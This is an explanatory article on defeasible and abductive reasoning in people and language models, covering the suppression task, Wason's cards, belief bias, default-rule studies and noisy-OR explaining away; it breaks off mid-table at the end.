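# Do language models draw defeasible and abductive inferences as people do?

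## Defeasible and abductive inference, and what it means to reason like a person

A defeasible inference is reasonable given the information available, but new information can overturn it. An abductive inference goes from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. People make both kinds of inference in everyday life. Doctors reason abductively when they settle on the disease that best explains a patient's symptoms, and so does anyone who finds crumbs and an empty milk carton on the kitchen table in the morning and concludes that a housemate got up for a snack. Logicians have built formal systems for such inferences, and psychologists have tested for decades how people draw them. Since about 2022, researchers have also given the same or similar problems to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

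### Conclusions that new information can overturn

If rain always wets the lawn and it rained last night, then the lawn got wet. This is a deduction, so if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true as well. Now suppose someone who slept through the night sees wet grass in the morning and concludes that it rained. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) use this as their stock example of abduction and point out that a sprinkler could have wet the grass instead. If a neighbour mentions that the sprinkler was on at six, the conclusion about rain loses most of its support (psychologists call this explaining away). The observer can then give up that conclusion and still believe that the grass is wet and that rain wets grass.

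Logicians describe the difference with a property called monotonicity. Write $\Gamma$ for a set of premises and $\Gamma \vdash A$ for "A follows from $\Gamma$". Inference is monotonic if, for any further premises $\Delta$,

$$\text{if } \Gamma \vdash A, \text{ then } \Gamma \cup \Delta \vdash A.$$

In deduction, if A follows from a set of premises, it also follows from any larger set that contains them. Given that it rained and that rain always wets the lawn, it follows that the lawn got wet, whether or not the sprinkler was on. This holds even where it looks absurd, as when we add the premise that the lawn stayed dry. The premises then contradict each other, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, including "the lawn got wet".

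The inference to rain is defeasible because a new premise can undermine it. It is fair to conclude from "the grass is wet" and "rain wets grass" that it rained, but not once we add "the sprinkler ran at six." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives a similar example with wet streets, in which the reasoner withdraws the conclusion on recalling that today is street-cleaning day and that the roofs are dry. Street cleaning is another possible cause and leaves rain possible, whereas dry roofs are direct evidence against rain.

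Most non-monotonic logics keep a weaker form of monotonicity called cautious monotony. If A and B both follow from some premises, B still follows when A is added to the premises. For example, someone who infers from a wet lawn that it rained and that the road is wet should still conclude that it rained after finding that the road is wet. These logics also need ways to resolve conflicts between default rules, which normally hold but have exceptions. Birds normally fly and penguins normally don't, so a penguin called Tweety presumably doesn't, because the rule about the narrower class takes precedence. Some conflicts can't be resolved this way because neither class is narrower. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, the rules conflict for Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. A "skeptical" reasoner draws neither conclusion, while a "credulous" one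 keeps both available and leaves the choice for later.

The Tweety example also shows that defeasible inference is a broader category than abduction. Concluding that a bird flies because birds normally do is a prediction from a rule, not an explanation. Induction from statistics is defeasible too. If 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, then Louise, a Flemish college student, probably does, though she may be in the other four per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) distinguishes abduction by its appeal to explanation. Every abductive inference is defeasible, because a better explanation can always turn up.

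### Four inferences from one "if"

Many of the experiments use conditionals, sentences of the form "if p, then q", in which p is the antecedent and q the consequent. People express much of what they know in conditionals, from proverbs to law, science and mathematics, as *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025) illustrates. A second premise can affirm or deny either part of a conditional such as "If it rained, then the grass is wet", so there are four possible inferences.

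| Inference | Second premise | Conclusion | Deductively valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | It rained | The grass is wet | Yes |
| Modus tollens | The grass is not wet | It did not rain | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | The grass is wet | It rained | No |
| Denying the antecedent | It did not rain | The grass is not wet | No |

The last two are invalid because the sprinkler can wet the grass on a night without rain. People still often accept them, though less often than the two valid inferences, and they accept modus ponens more readily than modus tollens.

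Inferring rain from wet grass has the same form as affirming the consequent. This is a fallacy as a deduction but can be sensible as a tentative explanation, and Floridi and colleagues stress how small the difference between the two is. An experimenter who marks "it rained" as a mistake therefore assumes that the participant meant the conclusion to be certain, when some participants may have meant only that it was likely.

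Modus ponens can also be unreliable in everyday reasoning. Evans, in *Deductive Reasoning*, gives the example of telling a commuter that if you take the 8.00 am train, you will arrive at work on time. This is good advice, but it fails if the train breaks down. A breakdown is a disabler, a condition that can stop q from following even though p holds. A tarpaulin over the lawn would be a disabler for the rain. The sprinkler is an alternative, which can bring about q without p. A strict logician can answer that the breakdown proves the conditional false, so modus ponens is still valid, but most people who take trains go on using the conditional as a rule with exceptions. In the best-known experiments on this subject, merely mentioning a possible disabler made people less willing to draw modus ponens, an effect known as suppression.

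### Finding an explanation and choosing one

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term "abduction" and gave it a schema. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course. The conclusion, deliberately weak, is that there is reason to suspect that A is true. Peirce also held that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces a new idea. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that A already appears in the second premise, so whoever applies the schema must have thought of A beforehand. Peirce had recognized this himself, writing in *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* that nobody can abductively infer A until its entire content is present in that premise. The schema describes how a reasoner comes to take a hypothesis seriously, but not where the hypothesis came from.

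Most philosophers now use "abduction" to mean something closer to what Gilbert Harman called "the inference to the best explanation" in 1965. In Harman's version, a reasoner compares the hypotheses that might explain the evidence, and is warranted in inferring one only after rejecting the others because it explains the evidence better than they do. Aizawa (2025), in *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, points out that Harman wrote only two sentences on what makes an explanation better, naming simplicity, plausibility, how much the hypothesis explains and how ad hoc it seems, and left these terms undefined. The omission matters more for anyone who wants to mark an answer right or wrong than for Harman's own purpose, which was to argue that generalising from observed cases is a special case of explanatory inference.

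Later work, above all by Peter Lipton, divides abduction into two stages, generating candidate explanations and then selecting among them. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of abduction in language models around the same stages, because researchers have used the word for very different tasks. Some tests require a model to write an explanation from scratch, while others provide a list to choose from. The survey links this inconsistent usage to contradictory findings in the literature. One earlier review rated abduction the easiest kind of reasoning for models, while another study found that models good at deduction struggled with it.

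A reasoner can be good at one stage and poor at the other. Someone who has thought only of rain and dew may weigh the two carefully and still never consider the sprinkler. A standing objection to inference to the best explanation is that it selects only the best of the hypotheses someone happened to think of, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". A multiple-choice test avoids this problem by including the right answer among the options, but it then doesn't test the ability to come up with hypotheses, which may be the harder half of the task.

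### Right by which standard?

We can compare a reasoner's answer with what people answer, what a formal theory prescribes, or what experts judge acceptable. These standards can conflict even on simple problems, such as the library search in *On Reasoning with Default Rules and Exceptions* (Elio and Pelletier, 1996). *Cardiac News* and *Drug Developments* are medical journals, and medical journals are usually in the Health Sciences library. *Cardiac News* is an exception, because the Department of Medicine keeps it in a reading room. The task is to say where *Drug Developments* is.

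In classical logic, nothing follows about where *Drug Developments* is, because "usually" allows exceptions and it could be another exception. Researchers who design non-monotonic logics conclude that it is in the Health Sciences library. Their answer is recorded in a list of benchmark problems that the computer scientist Vladimir Lifschitz published in 1989, with the answers that specialists generally accepted. In this family of problems, one exception has no bearing on any other object.

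Elio and Pelletier gave four problems of this type, in several cover stories, to 69 people and told them there were no right or wrong answers. When the problem mentioned no features shared by the two objects, 70% of answers followed the default rule, as the specialists would. This fell to 54% in a second group, which read about superficial shared features such as light-blue covers. For a third group, the shared features could explain the exception: both journals were expensive, copies had gone missing, and medical students used them every day. Only 45% of that group's answers followed the rule, and 21% were "can't tell".

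A model that answers "in the Health Sciences library" to the third version agrees with the specialists' list, but it goes beyond what classical logic supports and disagrees with more than half of the human answers. A model that answers "can't tell" is correct by classical logic but wrong by the specialists' list, and it agrees with about a fifth of the human answers. These percentages are a rough guide to the journal story, because the groups were small (23 people each) and the figures pool all four problems. The people who departed from the list do not look careless, because they seem to have asked why the first journal was an exception and whether the reason carried over, which is an abductive step.

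The specialists and the public also disagreed in an earlier study, Elio and Pelletier's (1993) *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, in which 80 psychology students gave the listed answer 58.5% of the time on the basic problems. On the Quaker and Republican conflict, where the listed answer is that no conclusion follows, half of the people in a pilot test drew one, and they split evenly between the two possibilities. Answers also depended on whom the question was about. Some students had to say what a robot should conclude, and on two of the four basic problems they chose "can't tell" more often for the robot than other students did for themselves. On the other two they had the robot apply the default rule more often, so the result doesn't show a general preference for cautious machines.

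Elio and Pelletier argue that in default reasoning, unlike deduction, the conclusions people draw define what an artificial system should achieve. Researchers in the field had justified their logics by how well people get along in the world with such reasoning, but then relied on their own intuitions about what people infer. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead scored 28 models against expert judgments from the literature. They took no position on whether those judgments are correct and noted that human participants may answer differently. Both standards are defensible, but they suit different questions. A high score against expert judgments is evidence that a model reasons as people do only to the extent that people would give the same answers.

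### Same answers, same errors, same process

Agreement with people can mean three things, the weakest of which is that a model gives the same answers. If most people say that the second journal is in the library, a model could give that answer through many different procedures, including simply applying whatever rule the problem mentions.

Shared errors are stronger evidence of humanlike reasoning than shared correct answers. A model that accepts the two valid inferences from "if" and rejects the two fallacies is more logical than most people, and therefore a poor match for them. A more humanlike model would accept "the grass is wet, so it rained" about as often as people do, and less often after the same hints. There are usually more ways to be wrong than to be right, so a match in the pattern of mistakes is less likely to be a coincidence. It is still not conclusive, because models learn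 from text that people wrote, which contains human mistakes as well as human reasoning.

In the most demanding sense, a model reasons like a person only if it reaches its answers by the same process. Floridi and colleagues deny that models do this. They argue that a model produces words that are likely to come next given its training, without testing hypotheses or checking them against the world, and that its output looks abductive because the training text is full of human explanations. If they are right, agreement in answers cannot establish a shared process. But their argument starts from how developers build and run the models, and we can know that a model predicts the next word without knowing what computation produces the prediction. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers think models develop an implicit picture of the world and reason within it to a limited extent.

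It is also uncertain how people reach these conclusions. Philosophers often write as if anyone who sees footprints on a beach and infers that someone walked there had first ruled out the alternatives. Aizawa replies that whether people do this is an empirical question, and that a beachcomber who has never heard of radioactive decay cannot have ruled it out as a cause of foot-shaped hollows in the sand. Similarly, someone who sees wet grass and concludes that it rained may have considered a sprinkler or thought only of rain.

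### How researchers question a model

A researcher questions a model by sending it a prompt, the text it has to continue or answer. Small changes in the prompt can change which answer is correct. Kirkpatrick and Sterken gave models the premises that adults have driving licences and that Mary doesn't have one, and asked whether one can "defeasibly infer" that Mary isn't an adult. The expected answer was yes, but it was no when they asked instead whether this "deductively follows". A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt gives some worked examples first.

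The model responds one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score $z_i$ for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and at temperature 0 the program always picks that token. At temperature 1 it draws at random from the model's own distribution, so the same question can get different answers. Kirkpatrick and Sterken used both settings, and at temperature 1 they repeated most questions until they had ten identical answers in a row or twenty answers in all. The resulting percentage describes the spread of one model's output, whereas the percentage in a psychology experiment also describes differences among people.

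Researchers may also let the model write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers, often by adding a phrase such as "let's think step by step". Its effect on these problems is hard to predict. Among the models that Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested, which date from 2024 or earlier, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% on the uncontroversial problems without a chain of thought and nearly eight points less with one, while the May 2024 version of GPT-4o rose from 78.2% by more than seventeen points. Developers now train reasoning models to write such text by default. An older score from a model that could answer only "yes" or "no" and a newer score from a reasoning model were therefore measured under different conditions, even when the questions are identical.

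## How people reason with "if": the main experiments and theories

Many of the conditional problems that researchers now give to models come from psychology experiments, some more than fifty years old. The suppression task is the closest of these to defeasible inference. In this task, one added sentence leads most people to decline a conclusion that almost everyone accepts without that sentence.

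### Byrne's suppression task

In *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals*, Byrne (1989) gave three groups of people statements about a student. All three groups read that if she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library. The first group read no other conditional. The second also read that she will study late in the library if she has a textbook to read, which is an alternative reason to study there. The third read instead that she will study late in the library if it stays open, which brings to mind a disabler, namely a closed library.

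Participants then received one further fact, such as "She has an essay to finish", and had to say what necessarily followed. Here they could answer that she will study late, that she will not, or that she may or may not. There were four possible facts, one for each conditional inference, and twelve cases in all. *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (Dietz Saldanha and Kakas, 2020) gives the percentage of participants who drew each inference.

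| Conditionals | Modus ponens (essay, so library) | Modus tollens (no library, so no essay) | Affirming the consequent (library, so essay) | Denying the antecedent (no essay, so no library) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay only | 96% | 92% | 71% | 46% |
| Essay and textbook | 96% | 96% | 13% | 4% |
| Essay and open library | 38% | 33% | 54% | 63% |

Mentioning the textbook nearly eliminated the two fallacies without affecting the valid inferences, so people reasoned better by the standard of classical logic. Mentioning the library's opening hours lowered acceptance of modus ponens and modus tollens by almost 60 points each. The two extra sentences have the same logical form, "if r, then q", so people can only have told them apart by using what they know about libraries, textbooks and students.

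In the third group, the rates for the two fallacies changed by 17 percentage points each, in opposite directions. These smaller shifts deserve less weight because each percentage seems to be based on only about two dozen responses, since all twelve correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 24.

The main effect has held up in other experiments. Cariani and Rips (2015), in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, pooled studies that asked explicitly whether a conclusion follows, and found that typically only about half of the participants accept modus ponens when a second conditional suggests a disabler. According to a 1993 review they cite, 89% to 100% of adults accept modus ponens without such a suggestion, and 41% to 81% accept modus tollens. They warn that the evidence on the two fallacies is much thinner. A more direct wording also produces suppression. People become reluctant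 to infer that Alicia got wet in the rain after reading that she did not get wet if she remembered her umbrella.

Suppression still occurred when Cariani and Rips told participants that a conclusion follows logically only if it must be true whenever the premises are. Their two experiments, with 47 students in all, address the concern that participants misunderstood the question and reported what was likely when the experimenter wanted what was certain. Some studies asked only for confidence in the conclusion, and Cariani and Rips left those out of their tally.

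### Exceptions that people think of themselves

Disablers can affect people's inferences even when nobody mentions them. The psychologist Denise Cummins and colleagues showed this in 1991 with everyday causal conditionals. Some participants listed as many alternatives and disablers as they could for each conditional, and others judged the four inferences. People were less willing to accept modus ponens and modus tollens when a conditional had many disablers, and less willing to accept the two fallacies when it had many alternatives. "If you jump into the pool, you get wet" has hardly any disablers, so modus ponens feels secure, but there are many other ways to get wet. "If you strike the match, it lights" has many disablers, such as a damp match or wind, but few other things light a match.

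Cummins followed this up in *Naive theories and causal deduction* (1995), where alternatives and disablers affected judgments about causal arguments more strongly than logical form did, even though the task looks like a test of logic. An experimenter who keeps the form of a problem but swaps its topic has therefore changed the problem. Cariani and Rips caution that experiments that leave people to supply their own exceptions have given more variable results than experiments that state the exceptions, and are harder to interpret. One reason may be that the experimenter can't see which exceptions came to mind.

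### "If" as "if and only if"

A parent tells a child, "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars." The child will reasonably expect no money if the lawn isn't mowed, although the sentence doesn't literally say so. The linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky discussed such cases in 1971 and named the effect conditional perfection. The listener strengthens "if" to "if and only if", presumably because a parent who meant to pay anyway would have no reason to mention the lawn. On the strengthened reading, all four conditional inferences are valid.

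*Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (Sakama, 2024) connects this reading to the two fallacies, which people often make as practical inferences in daily life. The reading is especially natural with permissions. People readily rephrase "a customer can drink alcohol if over 18" as "only if over 18". Wording also affects how easy an inference is. Modus ponens is easier than modus tollens with "if p then q", but harder with "p only if q".

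Conditional perfection is itself defeasible. The parent can add that washing the car also earns five dollars without contradicting the first promise. The child should then stop inferring that someone who didn't mow the lawn didn't earn five dollars, or that someone who earned five dollars mowed the lawn. Mentioning the textbook had this effect in Byrne's second group. But perfection alone can't explain the results from Byrne's first group, where 71% affirmed the consequent and only 46% denied the antecedent, because anyone who consistently read the sentence as "if and only if" would have drawn both inferences.

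### Wason's four cards

In the suppression task, people draw conclusions from a conditional they are told to accept, whereas in the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, they decide how to check whether one is true. In the best-known version, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. People must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

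The standard answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Usually only about one person in ten chooses exactly those two cards. Most choose the E alone or the E and the 4, though nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule. Leaving out the 7 resembles a failure to use modus tollens.

People do far better with some other rules. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students to imagine being a police officer checking that anyone who drinks beer is over 19. The cards stood for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, an adult and a sixteen-year-old, and nearly three-quarters of the students correctly checked the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old. Rules about what people may or must do, which psychologists call deontic, often improve performance even when they are new. Familiar content, which first seemed to explain the result, doesn't always help.

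Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak explained this with permission schemas, general patterns that people learn from dealing with permissions. According to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*, someone who knows that an action requires permission also knows that it must not happen without permission, and can apply this to unfamiliar regulations. Leda Cosmides proposed instead that people have a specialised ability to detect cheaters.

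Stenning and van Lambalgen, a cognitive scientist and a logician, argue from tutorial dialogues with participants that the two versions are different tasks. The police officer takes the drinking rule as given and checks whether each person complies with it. With the letters and numbers, the participant must decide whether the rule is true, and so must first settle what would make it false. If the rule allows exceptions, as most everyday conditionals do, one odd number behind a vowel doesn't refute it. A wrong choice of cards may therefore come from a reasonable reading of "if" that the experimenter did not intend. This explanation may not cover everyone who picks the 4, but it does make the selection task a poor measure of logical ability on its own.

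### Believable conclusions

People also judge an argument partly by whether they already believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias and usually study it with syllogisms, arguments in which two premises relate three categories. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, placed syllogisms in short passages resembling news articles. For example, one valid argument has the premises that no cigarettes are inexpensive and some addictive things are inexpensive, and the believable conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout gives another valid argument, with the unbelievable conclusion that some cigarettes are not addictive. Other arguments had the same conclusions but were invalid. The table gives the percentage of participants who accepted each kind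 of argument.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 people) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 (64 people) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 (32 people) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 27% of the time when the two conflicted. Logic still had some influence, since people accepted unbelievable conclusions much more often when they were valid. Evans and colleagues rewrote the instructions for the third experiment to stress logical necessity, but beliefs still biased people's answers.

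They offer several explanations for why belief matters more when an argument is invalid. People may accept a conclusion they believe without checking the argument, and examine the argument only when they don't believe the conclusion. Or they may always check the argument, but rely on their beliefs when the premises neither prove nor rule out the conclusion. The second explanation makes some of the errors look like defeasible inference, because it is often reasonable to accept a conclusion that is consistent with the premises and probably true. But it doesn't justify rejecting valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, which about half of the participants did in two of the three experiments.

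In the third experiment, each participant saw two types of valid syllogism with unbelievable conclusions, and often accepted one but rejected the other. Of the 16 who accepted the first type, 9 accepted the other, as did 8 of the 16 who rejected the first. Evans and colleagues infer that logic and belief compete within each person, rather than that some people are logical and others biased.

### Mental models and mental rules

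Byrne explains suppression with the theory of mental models, which she developed with Philip Johnson-Laird. On this theory, people understand a conditional by imagining the possibilities compatible with it. Given "If she has an essay to write, she will study late", they first imagine the obvious possibility, in which she has an essay and studies late. That possibility is enough for modus ponens. Modus tollens requires people to imagine others, such as one in which she has no essay and doesn't study late, which explains why they find it harder.

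People reject an inference when they find a counterexample, a possibility in which the premises hold and the conclusion does not. On reading about the textbook, they think of an evening when she studies late without an essay, which is a counterexample to both fallacies. The library's opening hours make them think of an evening when she has an essay but the doors are locked, which is a counterexample to both valid inferences. Cummins's results fit this explanation well, since a conditional with many known exceptions has more counterexamples. *Counterexamples and the suppression of inferences* (Byrne, Espino and Santamaria, 1999) reports four experiments that tested the explanation against its rivals. One of the conditionals was about Lisa, who goes to a play if she meets her friend, and perhaps only if she has enough money.

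If the first conditional is true without exception, she can't have an essay to write and not study. The locked library therefore can't be a counterexample to an inference that takes that conditional as a premise. The theory has to add that the second conditional changes what people take the first to mean.

Mental logic theorists, who think that the mind applies formal rules such as modus ponens, use the same point to defend their view. They say that a rule applies only to premises a person accepts, and that the sentence about the library makes people doubt the first premise. Suppression is then compatible with a mental rule of modus ponens that never fails. If this is right, people should draw the inference again once they are assured that the library is open.

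Cariani and Rips also keep classical logic but attribute the change to the meaning of "if". On their account, "if p, then q" is true when q holds in every relevant situation where p holds, and the conversation determines which situations are relevant. At first people consider only typical evenings, when the library is open. Mentioning its hours makes them also consider evenings when it is closed, so they can no longer safely assert the first conditional.

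### Probabilistic accounts

In Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater's probabilistic account, people understand "if p, then q" as a claim that the probability of q given p, written $P(q \mid p)$, is high. They accept each inference to the degree that its conclusion is probable given the second premise. For modus tollens, this is $P(\neg p \mid \neg q)$, the probability that she has no essay given that she isn't studying late.

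An example with invented numbers illustrates how this produces suppression. Suppose the student has an essay on 50 evenings out of 100, and she studies late on 48 of them and on 6 of the other 50. If she also stays late to read textbooks, the number of late evenings without an essay might rise from 6 to 30. If instead the library closes early on half of all evenings, she studies late on only 24 evenings with an essay and 3 without. The four probabilities are then:

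| Situation | $P(q \mid p)$, modus ponens | $P(\neg p \mid \neg q)$, modus tollens | $P(p \mid q)$, affirming the consequent | $P(\neg q \mid \neg p)$, denying the antecedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay only | 96% | 96% | 89% | 88% |
| With textbooks | 96% | 91% | 62% | 40% |
| With early closing | 48% | 64% | 89% | 94% |

The alternative mainly lowers the figures for the two fallacies, and the disabler lowers those for the two valid inferences, as in Byrne's experiment. The calculation also gives a rise in denying the antecedent, as in her third group, but not the fall in affirming the consequent found there. Its results are far from the 4% and 13% in her second group, although other starting figures would fit better. The account also needs a way to turn a probability into a yes-or-no answer, because Byrne asked what necessarily followed, not how likely it was.

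Jonathan Evans and David Over hold a related view, that people judge "if p then q" by supposing that p is true and then considering how likely q seems. On their account, a disabler lowers people's confidence in the conditional itself, and so in the conclusion. Both accounts predict that suppression varies in degree, so the suppression of modus ponens should be weaker when the library almost never closes than when it often does.

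Researchers can test such accounts by giving people probabilities as premises. In modus ponens, if she has an essay with probability 0.8, and studies late with probability 0.9 when she has one, then the probability that she studies late is at least $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. It is at most 0.92, because she might also study late on every evening without an essay. Denying the antecedent gives much looser limits. If the probability that she has *no* essay is 0.8, and the 0.9 stays the same, the probability that she doesn't study late can lie anywhere from 0.02 to 0.82. *Human reasoning with imprecise probabilities* reports three experiments in which participants' answers agreed with the calculated limits much better for modus ponens than for denying the antecedent. People thus have some feeling for the probabilities involved, but are better at some inferences than others.

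### Non-monotonic logic and arguments

Stenning and van Lambalgen think the interesting reasoning in Byrne's task happens before anyone draws a conclusion. In *Semantic Interpretation as Computation in Nonmonotonic Logic* (2005), they describe a listener who first looks for an interpretation that makes everything the speaker says true. The listener takes "if p, then q" to mean "if p, and nothing abnormal is going on, then q". The listener also assumes a claim is false if nobody has given a reason to believe it, which logicians call closed-world reasoning. Passengers reason this way when they conclude that no train leaves at 3.15 because the timetable lists none.

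Applied to the student, this procedure turns the conditionals of the three groups into three different rules:

$$\text{Group 1:}\quad \text{library} \leftrightarrow \text{essay}$$

$$\text{Group 2:}\quad \text{library} \leftrightarrow (\text{essay or textbook})$$

$$\text{Group 3:}\quad \text{library} \leftrightarrow (\text{essay and open})$$

The double arrow means "if and only if". Under the first rule, all four inferences are valid. Under the second, an essay is still enough to bring her to the library, but her presence there no longer proves that she has one, so only modus ponens and modus tollens are valid. Under the third, modus ponens and modus tollens fail because an essay is no longer enough, and her absence may be due to a closed library. The two inferences usually called fallacies are valid under this rule, since she can't be in the library without an essay.

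These simple rules predict the direction of each large change in Byrne's data. The textbook affects the fallacies through the same mechanism as perfection, in which the listener assumes that the speaker has mentioned all the relevant conditions and revises the rule when another appears. But the rules predict that either everyone or no one will draw an inference, and the observed rates fall in between. On the first rule everyone should deny the antecedent, but only 46% did, and on the third nobody should draw modus ponens, but 38% did. The natural reply is that participants settled on different interpretations.

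Sakama's logic programs include a similar step and show how it leads to abduction. A program with the rules "rain wets the grass" and "a sprinkler wets the grass" derives a single reversed rule, "wet grass means rain or a sprinkler." If we add that the grass is wet and that it did not rain, the program concludes that the sprinkler was on. Reversing each rule separately would make wet grass imply both rain and a sprinkler, which would contradict the fact that it did not rain.

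Dietz Saldanha and Kakas try to explain why members of the same group disagree. They model reasoning as a contest between arguments for and against a conclusion. The essay and the first conditional together support the conclusion that she will study late. In the first two groups, the only opposing argument is the supposition that she won't, which is weaker than an argument from stated premises, so the conclusion is definite. In the third group, a participant may think of a stronger counterargument, that the library might not be open and, if it isn't, she can't study there. Neither argument defeats the other, so that participant regards the conclusion as merely plausible and answers "may or may not". Participants who never think of this counterargument still treat the conclusion as definite, which would account for the remaining 38%.

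These theories all predict that alternatives mainly suppress the fallacies and that disablers mainly suppress the valid inferences, so we can't use Byrne's percentages to choose among them. The theories differ on what changes when someone thinks of a disabler, which could be the set of counterexamples, the probability of the conclusion, or the meaning of the rule. A language model that reproduced the whole table of percentages would be equally compatible with all three.

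### When one exception leads people to expect another

Byrne's participants had to notice for themselves that a rule might have exceptions. Elio and Pelletier studied default rules, in which words such as "normally" make it explicit that there may be exceptions. People are less likely to apply such a rule to an object when they can see why another object is an exception to it, as in the problem of the two medical journals. They also hesitate to apply it to an object that is an exception to a different rule.

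One of the benchmark problems from the specialists' list tests whether an object that breaks one rule should still be expected to follow another. Blocks A and B are heavy. Heavy blocks are normally on the table, and heavy blocks are normally red. A is not on the table, and B is not red. The listed answer is that B is on the table and A is red, because breaking one rule is not supposed to affect the other. In 1993, Elio and Pelletier found that people applied the default to problems of this form only 44% of the time, compared with 60% or slightly more for three similar problems in which no object broke a second rule. When people were asked what a robot should conclude, they applied the default 53% of the time, compared with 59% to 76% for the other three.

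Elio and Pelletier suggest that people who find an object atypical in one way expect it to be atypical in others. They call this only "one interpretation", and the other answers give it limited support, because the people who resisted the default did not simply adopt the opposite conclusion. When people answered for themselves, just 17.5% said that the object behaved like the known exception. More gave some other answer, and 15% said they couldn't tell.

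None of the non-monotonic logics of the time allowed for this effect. Kirkpatrick and Sterken mention this human resistance and include a problem of the same kind in their test for models. The problem states that dogs are hairy and have four legs, and that Fido has three legs. The expected conclusion is that Fido is hairy. Most people would probably agree, since whatever caused a dog to lose a leg probably didn't cause it to lose its hair. If so, people aren't applying a general principle that something unusual in one respect is unusual in every respect. They may be asking what caused the first oddity, as they seem to have done with the journals.

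Other details that the logics treat as irrelevant also affected people's answers. In stories that gave the two objects no extra features in common, 76% of answers followed the default when people knew only that the first object was not in its usual place. This dropped to about 60% when they also knew where it was, for instance that an electric drill normally kept in the utility cabinet was on the workbench. In a pilot test, participants read that birds normally fly and ostriches don't, and almost 90% concluded that other birds fly. Adding that bats are animals and normally fly reduced this to 53%, and Elio and Pelletier had no explanation for the drop.

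Ford (2005) notes that psychologists tend to think people cope well with this kind of reasoning, and quotes Oaksford and Chater's contrast between poor performance in deduction and almost effortless common sense. Judged by the specialists' list, people's answers about blocks and birds look much less impressive. In *What Should Default Reasoning Be, by Default*, Elio and Pelletier reject that standard. They object that researchers who rely on their own intuitions overlook ambiguities in the problems and assume they know what ordinary statements about typical cases mean.

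A later experiment, *Psychological Evidence for Assumptions of Path-Based Inheritance Reasoning*, tested some of the assumptions behind these logics. People chained defaults to a limited extent, inferring that members of a subclass have the properties of the larger class. But their answers did not support the predictions about negative rules. Nor did they support the principle that a rule for a narrower class overrides one for a broader class when only the structure of the problem shows which class is narrower. Logicians use that principle to conclude that Tweety the penguin doesn't fly. Most people agree, but they already know that penguins don't fly, so their agreement is weak evidence that they use the principle.

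## How people infer causes and choose explanations

People's beliefs about causes seemed to shape their answers about default rules. Psychologists have also studied causal reasoning directly, by telling people which causes can produce an effect and then asking how likely one of the causes is, or which explanation is best. The experimenter nearly always supplies the possible causes, so we learn more from these experiments about how people choose an explanation than about how they think of one.

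### Two causes with one effect

The simplest structure for studying explaining away is a collider, in which two independent causes share one effect: $C_1 \to E \leftarrow C_2$. Rain and a sprinkler on a timer form a collider, with wet grass as the effect. To work out how far a reasoner should explain away, we need the probability of wet grass for each combination of causes. Researchers usually get it from a formula called the noisy-OR:

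$$P(E \mid C_1, C_2) = 1-(1-m_1)^{C_1}\,(1-m_2)^{C_2}\,(1-b)$$

Here $C_1$ is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. The strength $m_1$ is the probability that rain, when it falls, wets the grass by itself, so $1-m_1$ is the probability that it fails to. If it didn't rain, the exponent is 0 and the factor is 1, so rain doesn't affect the product. $C_2$ and $m_2$ are defined the same way for the sprinkler. The leak $b$ is the probability that the grass gets wet with neither rain nor sprinkler, perhaps from dew or a neighbour's hose. The product of the three factors is the probability that every cause fails, so 1 minus the product is the probability that at least one succeeds. If both strengths are 1 and the leak is 0, the formula reduces to an ordinary "or", as Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) note in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*.

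Suppose that rain and the sprinkler each have a prior probability of 0.3 and a strength of 0.8, and that the leak is 0.1. The grass is then wet with probability 0.10 if neither cause is present, $1 - 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.82$ if one is, and $1 - 0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.964$ if both are. Someone who sees wet grass and checks the sprinkler can now apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{wet, sprinkler off}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.82}{0.3 \times 0.82 + 0.7 \times 0.10} \approx 0.78$$

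$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{wet, sprinkler on}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.964}{0.3 \times 0.964 + 0.7 \times 0.82} \approx 0.34$$

Learning that the sprinkler was on brings the probability of rain almost back to 0.3, its value before anyone looked at the grass. The table shows the same calculation with a leak of 0.4.

| Leak | Rain, if the sprinkler is unknown | Rain, if the sprinkler was off | Rain, if the sprinkler was on |
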